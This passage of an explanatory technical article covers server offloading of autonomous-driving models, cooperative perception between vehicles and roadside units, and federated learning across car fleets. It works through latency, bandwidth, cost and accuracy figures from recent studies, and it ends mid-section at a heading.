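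In the model, a 5G cell has 50 MHz for uplinks and carries 5 bits per second per hertz, or 250 Mbit/s. That is enough for ten cars sending features at 25 Mbit/s, or about nine after accounting for interference between their signals. 5G reaches capacity when about 9 per cent of the city's vehicles offload features, or about 2 per cent if they send sensor data. 5G-Advanced, an upgrade to 5G, would carry about 27 cars per cell. A 6G cell would carry hundreds, if the networks meet the targets that the calculation uses in place of measurements.

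The 9 per cent could be too high or too low. The calculation gives the cars the cell's entire uplink and leaves nothing for phones. It also spreads the cars evenly, while Parsa and colleagues note that busy cells may see three to five times the average load, which would lower the limit there to 2 or 3 per cent. However, private cars are mostly parked. If only 12 per cent of them were driving at once, rather than the 45 per cent that suits a mixture of private cars and robotaxis, 5G could serve features to about a third of the city's vehicles.

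Latency is a constraint as well as bandwidth. For the vision-language-action model, sensing, computing and acting take 132 to 164 ms on a 2025 GPU, which exceeds a 100 ms budget even before any network delay. In 2026, none of the 432 combinations of network, number of cars and type of data works for this model with that budget, while 293 work with a budget of 300 ms.

The latency budget can be stretched to 300 ms only if the car has its own controller that can brake and steer within 100 ms, because at 50 kilometres per hour the car travels more than 4 metres in 300 ms. The server can then advise on less urgent decisions, such as whether to wait behind the parked van or pass it. The onboard fallback controller does not need powerful hardware, since the compact end-to-end model runs on 85 TOPS.

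According to the calculation, the server will meet the 100 ms budget later, with computing time falling below 100 ms in 2027 and 6G making features workable in busy areas by about 2028. Both dates are uncertain. The forecast assumes that memory speed will at first grow by 31 per cent a year, based on NVIDIA's chips from 2020 to 2025, but the 2024 and 2025 chips in that series have the same memory speed. The 2028 date also depends on a 6G network being available by then.

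The assumed 5G delays are also optimistic, at about 10 ms on average to send, route and return the data, plus any wait for the shared uplink. This matches the 5G-MOBIX measurements for a server at the base station, but Dettinger and colleagues measured 150 ms or more to data centres, and the delay in the Ford was 60 ms or more. A city would need GPUs close to its base stations for the calculation to hold.

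### Whether the largest models are too slow

The claim that a large model can't respond within 100 ms depends on how the model produces its output. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. For each token, the GPU reads the model's weights from memory again, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle while it does. Parsa and colleagues assume 16 tokens of reasoning, each needing 15.6 GB of reading, and 17 steps for the path, each needing 22.9 GB. Reading the total of 639 GB at 5,600 GB a second takes 114 ms. The decoder, the part of the model that generates this output, therefore takes most of the time even though it does only about 3 per cent of the arithmetic.

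Parsa and colleagues acknowledge that this case is conservative. Using 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones would halve the reading time to 57 ms. By their figures, a server that receives features would then need about 103 ms, including sensing and acting. That is still slightly over budget, but 8-bit arithmetic would also shorten the rest of the computation.

Writing the path step by step accounts for 61 per cent of the reading, but the model they took as their example does not write its path that way. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the code of that model, NVIDIA's openly released Alpamayo 1, in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. The model writes its reasoning token by token, but for the path it starts with random steering and acceleration values covering the next 6.4 seconds and refines them in ten passes, each handling all 64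 time steps at once. It can also propose several paths, by default with separate reasoning for each. Sharing one piece of reasoning among the paths and removing unnecessary copying cut the delay by up to 69 per cent. However, preparing the input alone took about a quarter of a second on the desktop machine they used.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashDrive*, went further with the newer Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion weights. On a workstation GPU, it took 717 ms per decision. They reduced this to 151 ms, mostly by avoiding repeated work:

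- The model looks at the last four pictures from each of four cameras, and three of the four are the same as last time. Processing only the new one made the image stages about three times as fast.
- A small helper model drafts several tokens of reasoning at once, and the large model checks them together. Driving comments are short and predictable, so it accepts most of each draft. This cut the writing time from 272 to 58 ms.
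- The middle passes that refine the path change little, so the system reuses earlier results for four of the eight passes. That cut this stage from 114 to 48 ms.
- Storing most of the weights with 4 bits and doing the arithmetic with 8 brought the total from 176 to 151 ms.

Accuracy changed little. When the model generated six paths, the best one was on average 8 centimetres further from the true path than before. When it generated only one, that path was slightly closer than before. These tests used recordings and a simulator.

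Chips that fit in a vehicle do much worse, because their memory is slower. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculated that its model needs at least 108 ms on a desktop GPU and 340 ms on an embedded version of Thor. Thor is slightly faster at arithmetic in that comparison, but its memory delivers 273 GB a second, compared with 1,792 for the GPU. Thor also draws at most 130 watts, compared with 575 for the GPU. If Thor had to read the 639 GB that Parsa and colleagues assume, each decision would take 2.3 seconds, whatever its rating in TOPS.

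A measurement from a walking robot is in the same range. *ASENA* (2026) ran a navigation model on the same kind of chip in about 2.8 seconds. Using 8-bit weights and a smaller vocabulary cut that to 877 ms, 78 per cent of which was still spent generating tokens. Lower precision also changed some decisions. On 256 test inputs, an earlier 8-bit version chose the same first waypoint as the original about 90 per cent of the time and the same complete path about 75 per cent of the time.

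Some driving models take longer to process images than language. In *MindDrive* (2025), a decision takes about 540 ms on an older data-centre GPU, including 400 ms for the image encoder and 50 ms for each of two small language models. If the car sent features to the server, it would still have to run the encoder, the slowest part of this model. The best place to split a network therefore depends on the network, so a general rule in favour of sending features is hard to defend.

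None of these timings comes from a car on the road. Assuming 16-bit weights and step-by-step paths makes the server look slower than it needs to be, but dropping those assumptions would speed up the on-board computer too. The fastest result here, 151 ms, comes from the class of GPU that Parsa and colleagues use to price a fully equipped car, so such a car could meet the 300 ms budget without a network. The main reasons to use a server would then be to save money, electrical power and space.

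### Paying for a computer that is mostly parked

Parsa and colleagues estimate that on-board hardware costs $400 a year for the compact model, $1,000 for the vision-language model and $8,500 for the vision-language-action model. Splitting the compact model would save only part of $400, which is too little to justify using a server. For the largest model, sending features to a server avoids 2,450 of the 3,000 TOPS needed on board, saving about $6,900 a year.

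However, each request occupies a 2025 server GPU for about 145 ms, so a car that makes ten requests a second needs nearly one and a half GPUs while it drives. At $10,000 per GPU per year, that would cost $14,500 a year for a car that never stopped. For a private car on the road 5 per cent of the time, it would cost only $725 if trips were spread evenly over day and night. Because trips cluster at rush hour, the pool of GPUs has to be larger, and one three times as large as average demand requires would raise the cost to about $2,200 per car.

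In some countries, data costs more than the GPUs. *TURBO* collected consumer prices of $0.75 per gigabyte in the United States, $0.27 in China and $0.001 in Israel. At 25 Mbit/s, the same private car would use about 4,900 GB a year, which costs $3,700 at the American price and $5 at the Israeli one. In the United States, GPUs and data together would use up about $5,900 of the $6,900 saved, not counting server sites, electricity or the fallback computer in the car. This estimate is pessimistic because fleet operators would probably pay less for data than consumers, but the remaining saving depends heavily on the mobile contract.

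Robotaxis gain much less from sharing. A $40,000 H100 costs as much as renting one for 44 years of an average American's driving, but only 3 years of a robotaxi's, according to the same project. A robotaxi company might as well put the hardware in the car, as Waymo does.

A better argument for servers is the age of the cars, which averages 12.5 years for light vehicles on American roads. Owners bring in only 52 to 64 per cent of cars recalled for safety defects, even though the repair is free, and few would pay for a new driving computer. A server could run a newer driving model for an old car without a workshop visit, provided that the car's own computer can still drive safely without the server.

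### Changing servers on the move

A moving car keeps leaving the area its edge server covers. *Energy-Efficient Task Computation at the Edge for Vehicular Services* (Parastar, Caso and colleagues, 2025) examined connection records from about 60,000 cars on a European mobile network over three weekdays. In an hour, 60 per cent of the cars used five base stations or fewer, and 16 per cent used only one. Nearly all the base stations a car used in a given hour were ones it had used in the preceding day. An operator can therefore often guess where a car will connect next without tracking its exact position.

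They then simulated offloading on the operator's real network layout, which had 26 small server sites, one medium and one large, over an area of 157 by 192 kilometres. If a car left a site's coverage before its task finished, the task restarted elsewhere. A method that considered each car's habits and assigned mobile cars to a site with wider coverage used 78 per cent less energy than one that ignored movement, largely because it restarted fewer tasks.

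Wider coverage adds little delay in this network. A formula fitted to the operator's measurements gives about 1.2 ms plus 1.4 ms for every 100 kilometres. The main obstacle is capacity, because the large site has only 2.4 times the computing power of a small one. The 26 small sites together have nearly 11 times as much as the large site, so most of the work has to stay local.

A crowded site can also fail abruptly. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Task Offloading of Vehicular Edge Computing with Parallel Computation Queues* that a server has no queue until tasks outnumber processors, after which delays rise sharply. If eight GPUs have each just started a 145 ms task when a ninth car's task arrives, that car's answer takes 290 ms, which is nearly the whole 300 ms budget before any network delay. The radio link has a similar limit, and a car that drives into a 5G cell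 where nine others are already sending features may not get its 25 Mbit/s.

Handover favours sending less data, because the car has to send it again when a task restarts. At ten decisions a second, each restart means resending about 10 megabits for sensor data, 2.5 for features or 0.3 for a summary. Handover also works against the shortcuts that made the large model fast. A server that processes only the newest picture has to keep the previous three from every camera in memory, and a new server starts without them. Either the old server passes them on, or the car resends all four sets of pictures and waits while the new server processes them. The car has to drive on its own models until the new server has caught up, and handovers are frequent on a fast road with small cells.

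## Sharing sensor features between vehicles and roadside units

When a pedestrian is about to step into the road from behind a parked lorry, an approaching car's cameras and lidar detect only the lorry. Even a better model running on a server could not find the pedestrian in the car's images. A car coming the other way or a camera on the traffic lights may have a clear view, and either could warn the approaching car before the pedestrian appears. Engineers call this cooperative perception. It gives the car a second view of the street as well as the extra computing power that offloading provides.

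Adding a second view improves detection on real roads, though estimates of the gain vary. *DAIR-V2X* (2022), the first large dataset recorded jointly by a car and roadside sensors at real intersections, reported an average gain of 15 points over a single car. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, divided the same recordings so that no scene appeared in both the training and the test data. In their test, one roadside unit raised car detection from 68.5 to 75.6 per cent. For V2X-Real, a dataset from two cars and two roadside units, they cite a rise from 21.2 to 35.8 per cent. Their own first test on V2X-Real showed a gain of only 1.6 points. In that test, they trained the model on part of the data, grouped pedestrians and trucks with cars, and ignored objects more than 76.8 metres away, many of which only another vehicle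 or a roadside unit can see.

### Raw data, features or detections

In early fusion, a partner sends its raw sensor data, and the receiving car runs its detector on the combined data. In late fusion, each partner runs its own detector and sends a list of boxes with confidence scores. In intermediate fusion, partners send features, and the receiver combines them with its own before detecting objects.

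In *V2X-ReaLO*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built all three into research vehicles and roadside units. They measured the delays over Wi-Fi, then replayed real recordings at normal speed with those delays added. The table gives accuracy as mAP. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least 50 per cent of the total area the two boxes cover.

| What the partner sends | Message size | Delay | Accuracy with another vehicle | Accuracy with a roadside unit |
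|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Detections | 3.63 KB | 10 ms | 16.6 | 24.4 |
| Lidar points | 3.7 MB | 144 ms | 17.5 | 26.7 |
| Compressed features | 840 KB | 42 ms | 27.4 | 30.3 |

At ten messages a second, sending detections takes about 0.3 Mbit/s, compressed features 67 Mbit/s and lidar points 296 Mbit/s. The features are smaller than the lidar points only because the system compresses them 32-fold from 25 MB per message.

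Sharing detections or raw data with another vehicle gave worse results than sharing nothing. Xiang and colleagues suspect that delays do more damage when both vehicles are moving. The feature-sharing results in the table were better, but they depend on how the receiver combines the features. With a roadside unit, the simplest feature method scored 24.1, slightly below the score for sharing detections.

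The averages also hide poor results for pedestrians. With another vehicle's features, pedestrian accuracy fell from 12.7 to 9.6 per cent, and with a roadside unit's it rose only from 13.5 to 14.1. The gains came from cars and trucks. *LR-V2X* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on V2X-Real without any delay, with pedestrian accuracy falling from 30.9 per cent for a car on its own to 17.4 with shared features. When a detection needed only 30 per cent overlap with the pedestrian's true box to count, the two were almost equal, at about 36 per cent. The shared features apparently locate pedestrians less precisely. Shifting a 60-centimetre-wide box sideways by 20 centimetres is enough to reduce the overlap to 50 per cent. A rough position might still be enough for a warning, but none of these scores is specific to pedestrians the car could not see by itself.

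### How feature sharing works

The partners first set their clocks to GPS time and exchange their positions and headings. In Xiang and colleagues' system, the sender uses the positions and headings to rotate and shift its lidar points into the receiver's coordinates. It then divides the ground into squares 40 centimetres wide, and a small neural network condenses the points above each square into a list of numbers. Together, these lists form a top-down feature map of the street.

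Most cells contain empty road or walls, so the sender can leave many of them out. *Where2comm* (2022) chose cells using a confidence map, which estimates how likely each cell is to contain an object. The sender transmits the high-confidence cells that the receiver has requested. Later systems refined the selection, and many still use a confidence map.

Next, the sender compresses the chosen cells. One common method uses a codebook, a numbered list of typical feature vectors that all partners store in advance. For a cell with features f, the sender finds the entry eₖ that is closest to f:

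k = argminⱼ ‖f − eⱼ‖²

The sender transmits only the number k, and the receiver looks up eₖ in the codebook. A cell with 64 values of 32 bits each takes 2,048 bits, while k takes 6 bits if the codebook has 64 entries. However, the receiver gets the nearest codebook vector instead of the actual one.

The sender then packs the data into a message. Xiang and colleagues measured about 19 ms for copying features from the GPU to main memory and less than half a millisecond for compressing and packing them. The receiver unpacks the message, stores it in a buffer and picks each partner's latest feature map that is close enough in time to its own. More elaborate receivers also estimate how far other road users have moved since the partner's scan.

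Finally, the receiver fuses the maps and runs a detector on the result. *F-Cooper* (2019), which introduced the sharing of lidar features, keeps the largest value wherever maps overlap. It performed about as well as an earlier system that shared raw points, while transmitting much less data. Newer methods learn how much weight to give each partner in each cell.

### Reducing the message to a few kilobytes

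In *QuantV2X*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared message types on V2X-Real, simulating a 27 Mbit/s link with an added random delay of up to 200 ms. Sending full features of 8.6 MB gave 34.8 per cent mAP, while sending only the cells selected by *Where2comm* gave 39.0 per cent at 0.30 MB. Their own codebook messages reached 42.2 per cent at 0.03 MB, compared with 40.8 per cent for CodeFilling, an older codebook method with equally small messages. With no delay or compression, the score was 43.5 per cent. Smaller messages explain only part of the improvement, because their system also runs its neural networks at lower precision and so finishes sooner.

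*Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner, 2026) reduced the message to 1.87 KB. The sender encodes the whole map coarsely and adds detail where a small network predicts it will help most. A patch of 16 by 16 cells takes 96 bits in coarse form and 1,584 in fine form. On DAIR-V2X, this method scored 60 per cent at the stricter threshold of 70 per cent overlap, compared with 52 per cent for uniform compression at 4.61 KB. Choosing the patches at random gave 57 per cent, so the network's selection adds about 3 points.

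Published message sizes depend on which data are counted. *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) points out that CodeFilling also has every vehicle broadcast a map of scores. At 16 bits per score, the map takes 80.6 KB on V2X-Real, more than twice the 0.03 MB in the comparison above. Better coding shrinks it to about 0.3 KB. With that coding, the paper's own method led CodeFilling by 4.9 points when messages were limited to 0.5 KB, but by only 1.3 points at 2 KB.

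Smaller messages also leave the receiver with less information when part of a message is lost in transmission. *LR-V2X* sends 128 KB messages and trains the receiver to fill gaps using the data that arrives and the car's own sensor data. In tests on DAIR-V2X with simulated losses, it scored 76.2 per cent with nothing lost and 66.9 per cent with nine-tenths of each message missing, compared with 59.3 per cent for a car using only its own sensors.

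### Delay and position error

If a partner's message is 100 ms old and the receiver does not correct for the delay, a vehicle moving at 50 kilometres per hour appears 1.4 metres behind its true position. For a car 4.5 metres long, the detected and true bounding boxes share 3.1 metres of a combined 5.9, an overlap of 53 per cent. The detection passes the 50 per cent threshold but fails the 70 per cent one. After 200 ms, the overlap is 24 per cent and the detection fails both.

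Average accuracy falls more slowly, because many vehicles at an intersection are parked or waiting. On DAIR-V2X, *Vehicle-Infrastructure Cooperative 3D Object Detection via Feature Flow Prediction* (2023) reports 64.1 per cent accuracy for shared raw data delayed by 100 ms and 61.1 per cent at 200 ms. Its method sends features and an estimate of how they are changing, so the receiver can project them forward. At 200 ms, it scored more than 2 points higher than shared raw data, with messages less than a tenth the size of the 1.4 MB raw data. *V2X-Seq* (2023) measured how well a car tracks vehicles over time. With shared raw data, a 200 ms delay lowered the score from 56.0 to 51.3 per cent, still well above the 39.3 per cent for a car using only its own sensors.

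Real radios can be much slower than this. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) recorded three cars and a roadside unit on real roads while measuring C-V2X, a cellular radio that lets vehicles communicate directly. Of the six systems tested, the one that sent the least data used 59.5 KB per partner. Messages from three partners took 893 ms to arrive, during which a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour travels 12.4 metres. The system's accuracy fell from 73 per cent on an unlimited network to 61 per cent. Another system needed 30 MB and 107 seconds, and its accuracy fell from 75 to 23 per cent, about as low as a single car with a basic detector. A single car with a stronger detector scored 38 per cent, or 56 per cent ignoring box height, so some of the gain from cooperation reflects a weak baseline.

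The measured delay implies a rate of 1.6 Mbit/s, or 20 KB per tenth of a second shared among all partners. At that rate, the 840 KB of features that crossed the Wi-Fi network in 42 ms would take 4.2 seconds. A 30 KB codebook message would take 150 ms, and the 1.87 KB message about 9 ms. Wu and colleagues also found that the radio lost 38 per cent of packets in a separate test with messages small enough for the channel.

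Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, used these measurements to test which cells a sender should transmit first. They kept the late messages as a background and added a small stream that arrived on time. Choosing cells by detection confidence recovered less than 5 per cent of the accuracy lost to delay, while choosing them at random recovered 8 per cent. Choosing the cells that had changed most since the receiver's last update recovered about 80 per cent, with 6 per cent of the data. A parked lorry, for example, gets high confidence even though the old map already shows it in the right place. Old maps also produce ghosts, which are false detections where a vehicle used to be. A fuller version of the method removed about nine in ten of them.

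To know what has changed, the sender keeps an exact copy of the receiver's map. This worked perfectly in a replay of recordings, in which the sender knew when each message would arrive. Over a radio link that loses packets, the receiver would have to confirm what it had received, or the sender's copy would stop matching the receiver's map.

Position errors displace even stationary objects, and the displacement caused by a heading error grows with distance. If a partner's heading is wrong by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres from its true position. The clearest measurements come from simulation. When Zhao and colleagues added random errors to the cars' positions in their audit, accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent as the typical error rose to 0.6 metres. The simulated roadside unit's position had no error, and many cars shared overlapping views, so errors on real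 roads could reduce accuracy more. In another simulation, *V2X-ViT* (2022) found that position error and delay together made early and late fusion less accurate than a single car.

The receiver's processing speed also matters. The model from that paper was the most accurate feature method in *V2X-ReaLO* when all data arrived in sync, at 39.8 per cent, but it fell to 26.6 per cent in real-time replay, below a simpler method. It takes 118 ms to process each set of feature maps, and the street has changed by the time it finishes.

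### Incompatible models and missing partners

As with offloading, the sender's and receiver's networks have to match, but two carmakers can train equally good networks that describe a cyclist in different numbers. *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that most methods assume identical encoders (the network layers that produce the features) and that accuracy drops sharply when the encoders differ. Training different encoders together can solve this. On DAIR-V2X, *QuantV2X* scored 75.5 per cent with two different lidar encoders and 66.7 per cent with a lidar and a camera. But rival carmakers would then have to agree on a shared codebook and keep every new version of their models compatible with it. Sending a list of detected objects instead avoids most of this, since a box around a cyclist means much the same to any manufacturer.

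The car also needs a partner with the right view. Connected vehicles made up about 6 per cent of traffic on a road corridor that Zhao and colleagues cite. If only one vehicle could see the pedestrian, the chance that it could send a warning would be about 6 per cent, even if every connected vehicle could share sensor data. Partners are more often available in research datasets, because the vehicles travel together. In V2X-Real, the share of recorded moments with no partner within 70 metres was 27 per cent in one part of the dataset and almost zero in another.

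Roadside units could help while connected vehicles are rare, although how much is uncertain. In one comparison, the gain from a roadside unit within a single scene was 4.0 points without other connected vehicles nearby and 2.3 points with them. The gap was seventeenfold when the comparison included different streets, but most of that came from differences between the streets. The United States aims to have vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication at a quarter of the signalised intersections in its 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, but those intersections will not necessarily have cameras or lidar data to share.

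### False messages

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) showed that a malicious partner can also add or remove objects in a victim's view, causing hard braking or a higher risk of collision. Removal is easier when partners share features rather than lists of detections, because the receiver combines the features with its own before detecting anything. False features can therefore hide a pedestrian whom the car would have detected alone. Unlike a poisoned training update, a false message affects only the cars that receive it at that moment, but they have almost no time to check it.

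Vehicles can detect attacks by comparing what they see and looking for contradictions. In simulation, this exposed 91.5 per cent of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, with 3 per cent false alarms. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a subtler attack that slightly shifts the apparent positions of real objects, so that the victim predicts the wrong movement. On a simulated dataset and on V2X-Real, it caused dangerous reactions such as needless hard braking in up to half of the scenarios, and it mostly evaded existing defences.

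Being too suspicious of partners' data can also reduce performance. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, random noise from one partner lowered performance by only 0.7 points, because other vehicles saw the same objects. Two filters meant to exclude untrustworthy partners lowered it by 13 and 21 points because they discarded honest data. However, random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack, and the pedestrian behind the lorry may be visible to only one partner, so there would be nothing to compare its message with. A digital signature can establish who sent a message, but not whether its contents are true.

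### What current standards carry

European standards support the sharing of detections. *Collective Perception Service* (2023), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines a collective perception message and how vehicles and roadside units handle it. The message carries information about detected objects, so partners do not need to use the same neural network. ETSI's later *Interoperability tests specification* (2024) is for checking that different suppliers' equipment works together. Klöppel-Gersdorf and Otto (2021) point out that even these short messages can burden a shared channel. ETSI has devised ways to limit the load.

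Roadside equipment already sends such messages in trials. In *Cooperative Robotics Reinforced by Collective Perception for Traffic Moderation* (2026), roadside cameras reported approaching traffic to a robot controlling a merging point. The robot had no line of sight to the cameras or the test car. The cameras detected all 798 approaching vehicles, at an average distance of 110 metres, which gives about 8 seconds' notice at 50 kilometres per hour. Companies have also demonstrated collective perception for vulnerable road users in Berlin, according to *Berlin Technology Demonstrations Highlight Life-Saving Potential of Latest Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything Tech* by 5GAA, an industry association. 5GAA expected carmakers to begin fitting direct 5G radios in large numbers as early as 2026. The feature-sharing systems in *V2X-ReaLO* and *CooperScene*, by contrast, used research vehicles and specially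 equipped intersections.

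## Training one model across many vehicles

Offloading and shared sensor data help a car on its current street, while federated learning improves the model that the whole fleet will run later. Basic federated learning works best when every client has similar recordings, correct labels and a fast connection. Cars rarely have any of these, and much of the research on federated learning for vehicles is about compensating for the lack of one or another.

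### One round of federated averaging

Most systems use federated averaging, the algorithm in McMahan and colleagues' original paper. *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data* (Viala Bellander and Ghafir, 2023), a master's thesis written with the Swedish driving-software company Zenseact, describes it step by step.

The server picks some of the available cars at random and sends each of them the current model. Each car splits its own images into small batches. For every batch, it measures the model's error and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces it:

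w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here b is the batch, ℓ is the error, ∇ℓ is the slope of the error as the weights change, and η sets the size of the step. After going through its images once or several times, the car returns its new weights, perhaps with some noise added for privacy. The server averages the weights from all the cars, counting each car in proportion to the number of images it trained on:

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

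In this formula, wₖ stands for the weights from car k, nₖ for its number of images and n for the total number of images. The server sends out the result, and the next round begins.

Suppose three cars with 600, 300 and 100 images return 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for one weight. The new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.37. The server does the same for each of the model's millions of other weights.

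If the third car is the only one that has seen snow, averaging weakens what it learned. The car returned a weight of 1.0, but the fleet receives 0.37. The car can raise the weight again in the next round, but it still has only a tenth of the influence. Weighting cars by image count also favors repetitive data, since 600 pictures of a queue at a red light count for more than 100 pictures of a snowstorm.

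The server can use other proportions. *Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases each car's influence on the streets it drove through, and a street can count for more if it has heavy traffic, many accidents or a school. If a developer gave the snow car half the total influence, the weight in the example would be 0.65. The model would then do better in snow, but it could do worse on the dry roads where the other cars drive.

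### Uneven data and client drift

The snow car is one example of uneven data. *FedPylot* (2024), which simulates federated object detection for vehicles, covers three kinds of unevenness. Some cars have more images than others. The mix of objects also differs; for example, a car that commutes on a motorway records few pedestrians. Finally, the same kind of object can look different between cars, as a cyclist does in snow and in sunshine.

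Uneven data does the most harm when each car trains for many steps before sending back its update. Developers want many steps because they reduce the number of rounds, and therefore uploads. But each step fits a car's model more closely to its own recordings, which may make it less suited to the fleet as a whole. Researchers call this client drift.

Averaging models that cars have trained separately can give a worse result than training one model on their pooled data. Take a single weight w and two cars with equal numbers of images, one on dry roads and one in snow. The dry car's error is w², which is lowest when w is 0. The snow car's error is 9(w − 1)², which is lowest when w is 1 and rises nine times as steeply. The sum of the two errors is lowest at 0.9. If each car trains until its own error is as low as possible, the cars return 0 and 1, and the server averages them to 0.5. More rounds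 don't help, because the cars return the same two values every time. If each car takes only one small step per round, the average of their steps is the step that pooled training would have taken, and the weight approaches 0.9, but this takes many more rounds.

FedProx, a well-known variant of federated averaging, is a compromise. It adds a penalty for moving far from the model that the server sent out, so each car minimises

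Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w_t‖²

where Fₖ is the car's own error, w_t is the model at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty. With μ = 18, the weight in the example settles at 0.83 instead of 0.5. The price is speed, as each round now closes only 30 per cent of the remaining distance.

The benefit is less clear in driving models. *Closer to Reality* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that FedProx was slightly less accurate than plain averaging on one driving dataset and slightly more accurate on another. The simulated cars trained only the last layers of a model pretrained on a large general dataset, which probably left little room for drift.

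### Choosing cars by where they drive

Choosing cars at random wastes effort because some will lose their connection before they can upload, and cars on the same motorway will collect much the same data. *Sense4FL* chooses cars by their likely routes instead.

The server first sends the cars in a district a request to take part. Cars that accept send back their position and direction, and the server uses past traffic data to predict each car's possible routes and the time it will spend in each block. It then picks the cars and sets the block after which each one stops collecting images and starts training. A car that collects for longer gets a more varied set of images but has less time left to train and upload.

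To compare routes, the server scores each one by how much its mix of objects differs from the whole district's. Suppose the district's objects are 60 per cent cars, 30 per cent pedestrians and 10 per cent cyclists. A vehicle on the bypass records 90, 8 and 2 per cent. The differences are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, which add up to a score of 0.60. A vehicle in the shopping streets records 30, 52 and 18 per cent, and also scores 0.60. But the two vehicles' combined images match the district's mix exactly, so the pair scores 0.

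Ma and colleagues prove that the limit on the training error rises with

δ × (average of the individual scores) + (score of the combined images)

where δ depends on how many steps each car trains for. With one step per round, δ is 0 and only the combined images matter, so the bypass and the shopping streets make an ideal pair. With two steps, δ is slightly more than 1. If δ is 1.1, that pair scores 0.66, while two vehicles that see the same fairly typical mix, each with a score of 0.30, get 0.63 and are the better choice. δ grows quickly with further steps, so a server that wants few rounds should prefer cars whose own routes are typical. This is client drift again, in a form that the server can use for planning. The proof assumes an error curve with a single valley, which neural networks don't have.

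The scores count only kinds of object, so recording a cyclist in a snowstorm adds no more to a car's score than recording one in sunshine. Because the method prefers typical routes, it may even exclude the cars with the most unusual recordings.

In the simulation, a chosen car must also finish training and uploading within 30 seconds. The detector, YOLOv7, has 36.9 million weights, which take about 15 seconds to upload at the assumed minimum of 40 Mbit/s. That leaves 15 seconds to train on 64 images. Ma and colleagues assume a car computer that performs 10 billion operations a second, which allows about 2.4 billion operations per image in that time. YOLOv7 needs roughly 100 billion operations to process one image, even without training on it. Real car computers are more than a thousand times faster than the assumed one, so they may be able to meet the deadline, but the simulation is weak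 evidence that they can.

In that simulation, which used real images from Singapore and Boston, choosing cars by route produced a more accurate detector than choosing at random, choosing the cars most likely to finish, or covering as many streets as possible. The simulation assumed mobile coverage everywhere, but on real roads a rule that favours cars likely to finish would tend to leave out places with a poor signal. Choosing by route is also hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' argument that federated learning hides a car's precise location, because every car that volunteers has to report where it is.

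### Waiting for slow cars

A 30-second deadline makes the rounds synchronous. The server waits until the deadline, averages the updates that have arrived and ignores the rest. Training done by late cars is wasted, and the same cars tend to be late because they have old computers or poor coverage.

In asynchronous training, the server doesn't wait. It mixes each update into the shared model as soon as it arrives:

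w ← (1 − α) w + α wₖ

An update may be out of date by the time it reaches the server. Suppose a car downloads version 40 of the model on Friday and uploads its update on Monday, when the server has reached version 55. The car's weights contain nothing from the 15 updates in between, so mixing them in undoes part of that work. Servers commonly compensate by reducing α, the weight given to an update, as the update ages. If a fresh update counts for 0.1 and the server divides this by one plus the number of versions missed, Monday's update counts for about 0.006, so a poorly connected car can take part but has hardly any influence on the model.

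Since training is not urgent, a fleet could also keep synchronous rounds and make them longer. One round a night would give most cars enough time to finish, and 50 rounds would take about seven weeks. Synchronous rounds also work well with secure aggregation, which has to add a group of updates together.

### Averaging at edge servers first

In a large fleet, each edge server can average the updates from nearby cars and send one model to the data centre, which averages the models from all the edge servers.

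If the edge servers also report how many images their cars used, the result is the same as before. Suppose the cars with 600 and 300 images use one edge server and the snow car uses another. The first edge server's average is (600 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.5) / 900 = 0.3, and the data centre's is (900 × 0.3 + 100 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.37. Weighting both edge servers equally would give 0.65.

This greatly reduces the traffic between the edge servers and the data centre, but each car must still send its whole update over the radio link, which is usually the slowest part of the connection. An edge server can also run several training rounds with its own cars before it sends an update to the data centre. That saves more traffic and adapts the model to the region, but the regional models then drift apart, just as the models on individual cars do.

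Cars can also train a shared model without a central server. Chellapandi and colleagues describe decentralised schemes in which each vehicle averages its model weights with those of its neighbours, so a server failure cannot halt training. But the direct radio link that Wu and colleagues measured delivered about 1.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending a 273 MB model to one neighbour would take about 23 minutes, far longer than two passing cars stay in range.

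### What an update costs to send

The size of an update is the number of weights times the number of bytes per weight. A detector with about 68 million weights at 32 bits, or 4 bytes, takes up about 273 MB, and uploading it at 20 Mbit/s takes 109 seconds. A driving model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 20 GB. Each upload would take more than two hours at the same speed and would cost $15 at the American consumer price of $0.75 per gigabyte. Each car also has to download the model at the start of the round, although downloads on mobile networks are usually faster than uploads.

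A better argument for federated learning than reduced traffic is that the recordings stay in the car. The traffic savings that researchers often claim depend on the comparison. Ma and colleagues compare a 52 MB detector with the raw video from one camera, at 1,493 Mbit/s, which makes an update about the size of 0.3 seconds of video. But a carmaker wouldn't upload raw video. A car that sent a 273 MB update in each of 50 rounds would upload 13.7 GB, as much as the selected clips from about 137 hours of driving at Ghost's upper limit of 100 MB an hour. The survey *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems* (Quan, Pathirana and colleagues, 2025) also warns that repeated rounds can use more data in total than pooled training.

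### Making the update smaller

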